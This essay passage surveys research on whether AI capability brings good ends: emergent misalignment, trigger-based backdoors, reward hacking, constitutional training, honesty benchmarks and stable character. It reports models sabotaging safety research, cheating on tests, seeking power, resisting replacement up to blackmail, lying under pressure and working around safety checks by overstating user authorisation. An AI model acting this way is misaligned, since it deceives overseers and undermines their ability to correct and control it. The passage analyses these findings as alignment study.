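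The experiment shows that a model's tendencies can change a great deal while its abilities stay roughly the same. It does not directly test whether greater capability improves a model's ends, because GPT-4o could presumably write insecure code before the experiment. Such a change in tendencies can be hard to detect. In another version, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only if the request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise.

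Later studies found the same effect with other kinds of training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice, among other things, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in very small models. Betley and colleagues, publishing their work in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some cases. So the effect does not seem to be limited to weak models.

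In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar to the teaching control. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass when the program didn't work. It then became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

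One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and fine-tuning selects one of them. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's code is probably unpleasant in other ways, so the model generalises to a character who also gives cruel advice. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with a "toxic" character and helped to control the misaligned answers. A few hundred good examples undid most of the damage, so improving a model's tendencies is apparently as easy as worsening them.

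### Training a model to be good

A little good training might spread, just as a little bad training can. In their work on ethical characters, Del Pinal and colleagues tested this on their helpful but unsafe Mistral model. They used *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers using a written list of principles, the "constitution", and researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.

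They wrote four constitutions. One was based on consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, one on Kant's ethics of duty, and one on Aristotle's ethics of virtue. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to human beings. They trained each model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe ones. In some versions, all 500 safe answers concerned a single category, either harassment or illegal acts.

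Even this narrow training made the models much safer in general. The worst of them gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The models also learned more of their constitution than the safety examples seemed to contain. For example, those trained on consequentialist answers about harassment or crime became more likely to agree with consequentialist statements and less likely to agree with statements about absolute duties.

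This is good news for developers, but it does not suggest that competence itself leads toward particular ends. All the models started from the same Mistral model and developed different tendencies because the researchers gave them different principles.

In a related experiment, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) found that training for virtue can have drawbacks. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* compares three constitutions: an Aristotelian "Virtuous" one, a "Subordinate" one based on Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave, and a generic one about being helpful and harmless. The Virtuous constitution recommends honesty, justice and moderation, but also autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence.

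The researchers tested how often each model helped with harmful requests. They also asked the models 779 questions about whether they would endorse certain statements, including one that recommended gaining as much power and influence as possible to achieve one's goals. Other statements were about resisting human monitoring or wanting more abilities. The researchers think a very powerful system with these tendencies would be a danger to humanity.

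The Subordinate models were the easiest to misuse. The Virtuous models were better at refusing harmful requests, but they gave the most answers that suggested a desire for power or independence, while the Subordinate models gave the fewest. The same contrast appeared in much larger models, and in simulated office jobs where the model learned, for instance, that the organisation planned to replace it. The Virtuous models were more likely to act against such decisions, in ways that ranged from asking for reconsideration to blackmail.

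Making an AI system more obedient may reduce the danger from its own tendencies but increase the danger from its users, because a system that obeys every order will also obey harmful ones. If the system instead judges each order for itself, it may refuse good ones.

But "virtuous" may be the wrong word for what the experiment measured. The constitution called for autonomy and self-worth, so it is not very surprising that the models became more attached to their independence. A good judge accepts that a higher court can overrule her, even when she is sure she is right. A constitution that included such humility might produce a model that refuses to help a poisoner and also lets people switch it off. Del Pinal and colleagues say that we can't infer from their measure of risk what the Virtuous models would ultimately do with their independence.

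### Do more capable models score better on safety?

The fine-tuning experiments deliberately change a model's tendencies. A more direct approach is to compare models of different ability and see whether the more capable ones behave better.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, which combined its results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and similar subjects. They then measured how closely this score correlated with the model's results on safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation was about 0.8 for both a test of moral judgement and a test of truthful answers.

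Ren and colleagues took this as evidence that many supposed safety tests partly measure capability, not that capability brings good ends with it. They thought a company could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. The test of moral judgement mostly measures whether a model can recognise which actions people consider wrong, and a clever fraudster would do well on it. The truthfulness test includes common misconceptions, and a model that knows more will avoid more of them whether or not it is honest. On a test of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking, the more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

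In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else, for example by telling it to defend a company with something to hide. Larger models got more facts right, but they were not more honest.

Results for the newest models are also mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does better than Mythos 5 on most tests of ability and shows less misaligned behaviour overall. But it shows slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, even though it is much better at cybersecurity. It is also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept a user's claim to be authorised. It is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but less honest under pressure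 than other recent Claude models. If greater capability improved all of a model's tendencies, we would not expect some to get worse while others improved. But these models also differ in their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capability, and most of the tests are Anthropic's own.

Anthropic also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean up to a hundred cases per million. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Similarly, an employee who picks the lock of the records office to finish a report on time has a respectable end but gives too little weight to the reason for the lock.

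Greater ability can make this fault more serious without making the employee any more reckless. If he can't pick locks, a locked door will stop him. The children who began to lie after lessons in theory of mind may also have gained only an ability, since they had wanted the sweet all along. So a model can behave worse as it becomes more capable, even if its ends stay the same.

### Would a stable character help?

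A model that behaves well in tests may behave badly elsewhere, as the model with the hidden trigger did. It is natural to hope for something more like a character, which would stay the same whoever was watching. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, uses Aristotle to work out what having such a character would involve.

Aristotle distinguishes a virtuous person from one who is merely self-controlled. Both would return a lost wallet, but the self-controlled person has to overcome a wish to keep it. Someone who sees only that the wallet was returned cannot tell which kind of person returned it. Zare thinks the same is true of AI systems, because a model might give a good answer either because it is stably sensitive to the right reasons or because something in the question resembles a test.

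Zare holds that present language models do not have character in the full sense, which would require having something at stake in their own continued operation, a history that changes how they respond, and a lasting model of themselves that includes their values. A chatbot that looks up its notes on a previous conversation has a record of the past, but that past has not formed it the way years of facing danger form a brave soldier. These requirements are open to dispute. For example, it isn't obvious that an agent must be vulnerable to be reliably honest.

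Aristotle thought that vices, like virtues, are stable dispositions, and an AI system with a lasting character could be lastingly deceitful or domineering. Zare writes that character is "a source of robustness, not a guarantee of goodness". A system that needed to keep itself running might even acquire an excessive interest in its own survival.

Zare proposes a way to test for a stable disposition. Researchers would disturb a model's internal activity for some time, stop, and see whether it returned to its earlier way of responding without any reminder of its instructions. They would compare it with a model that behaved equally well in ordinary tests but had learned to do so differently. If only the first model recovered, its good behaviour would probably be more than a reaction to the tests. But a model with a settled habit of deceiving people might recover just as quickly, so researchers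 would still have to judge whether the restored behaviour was good.
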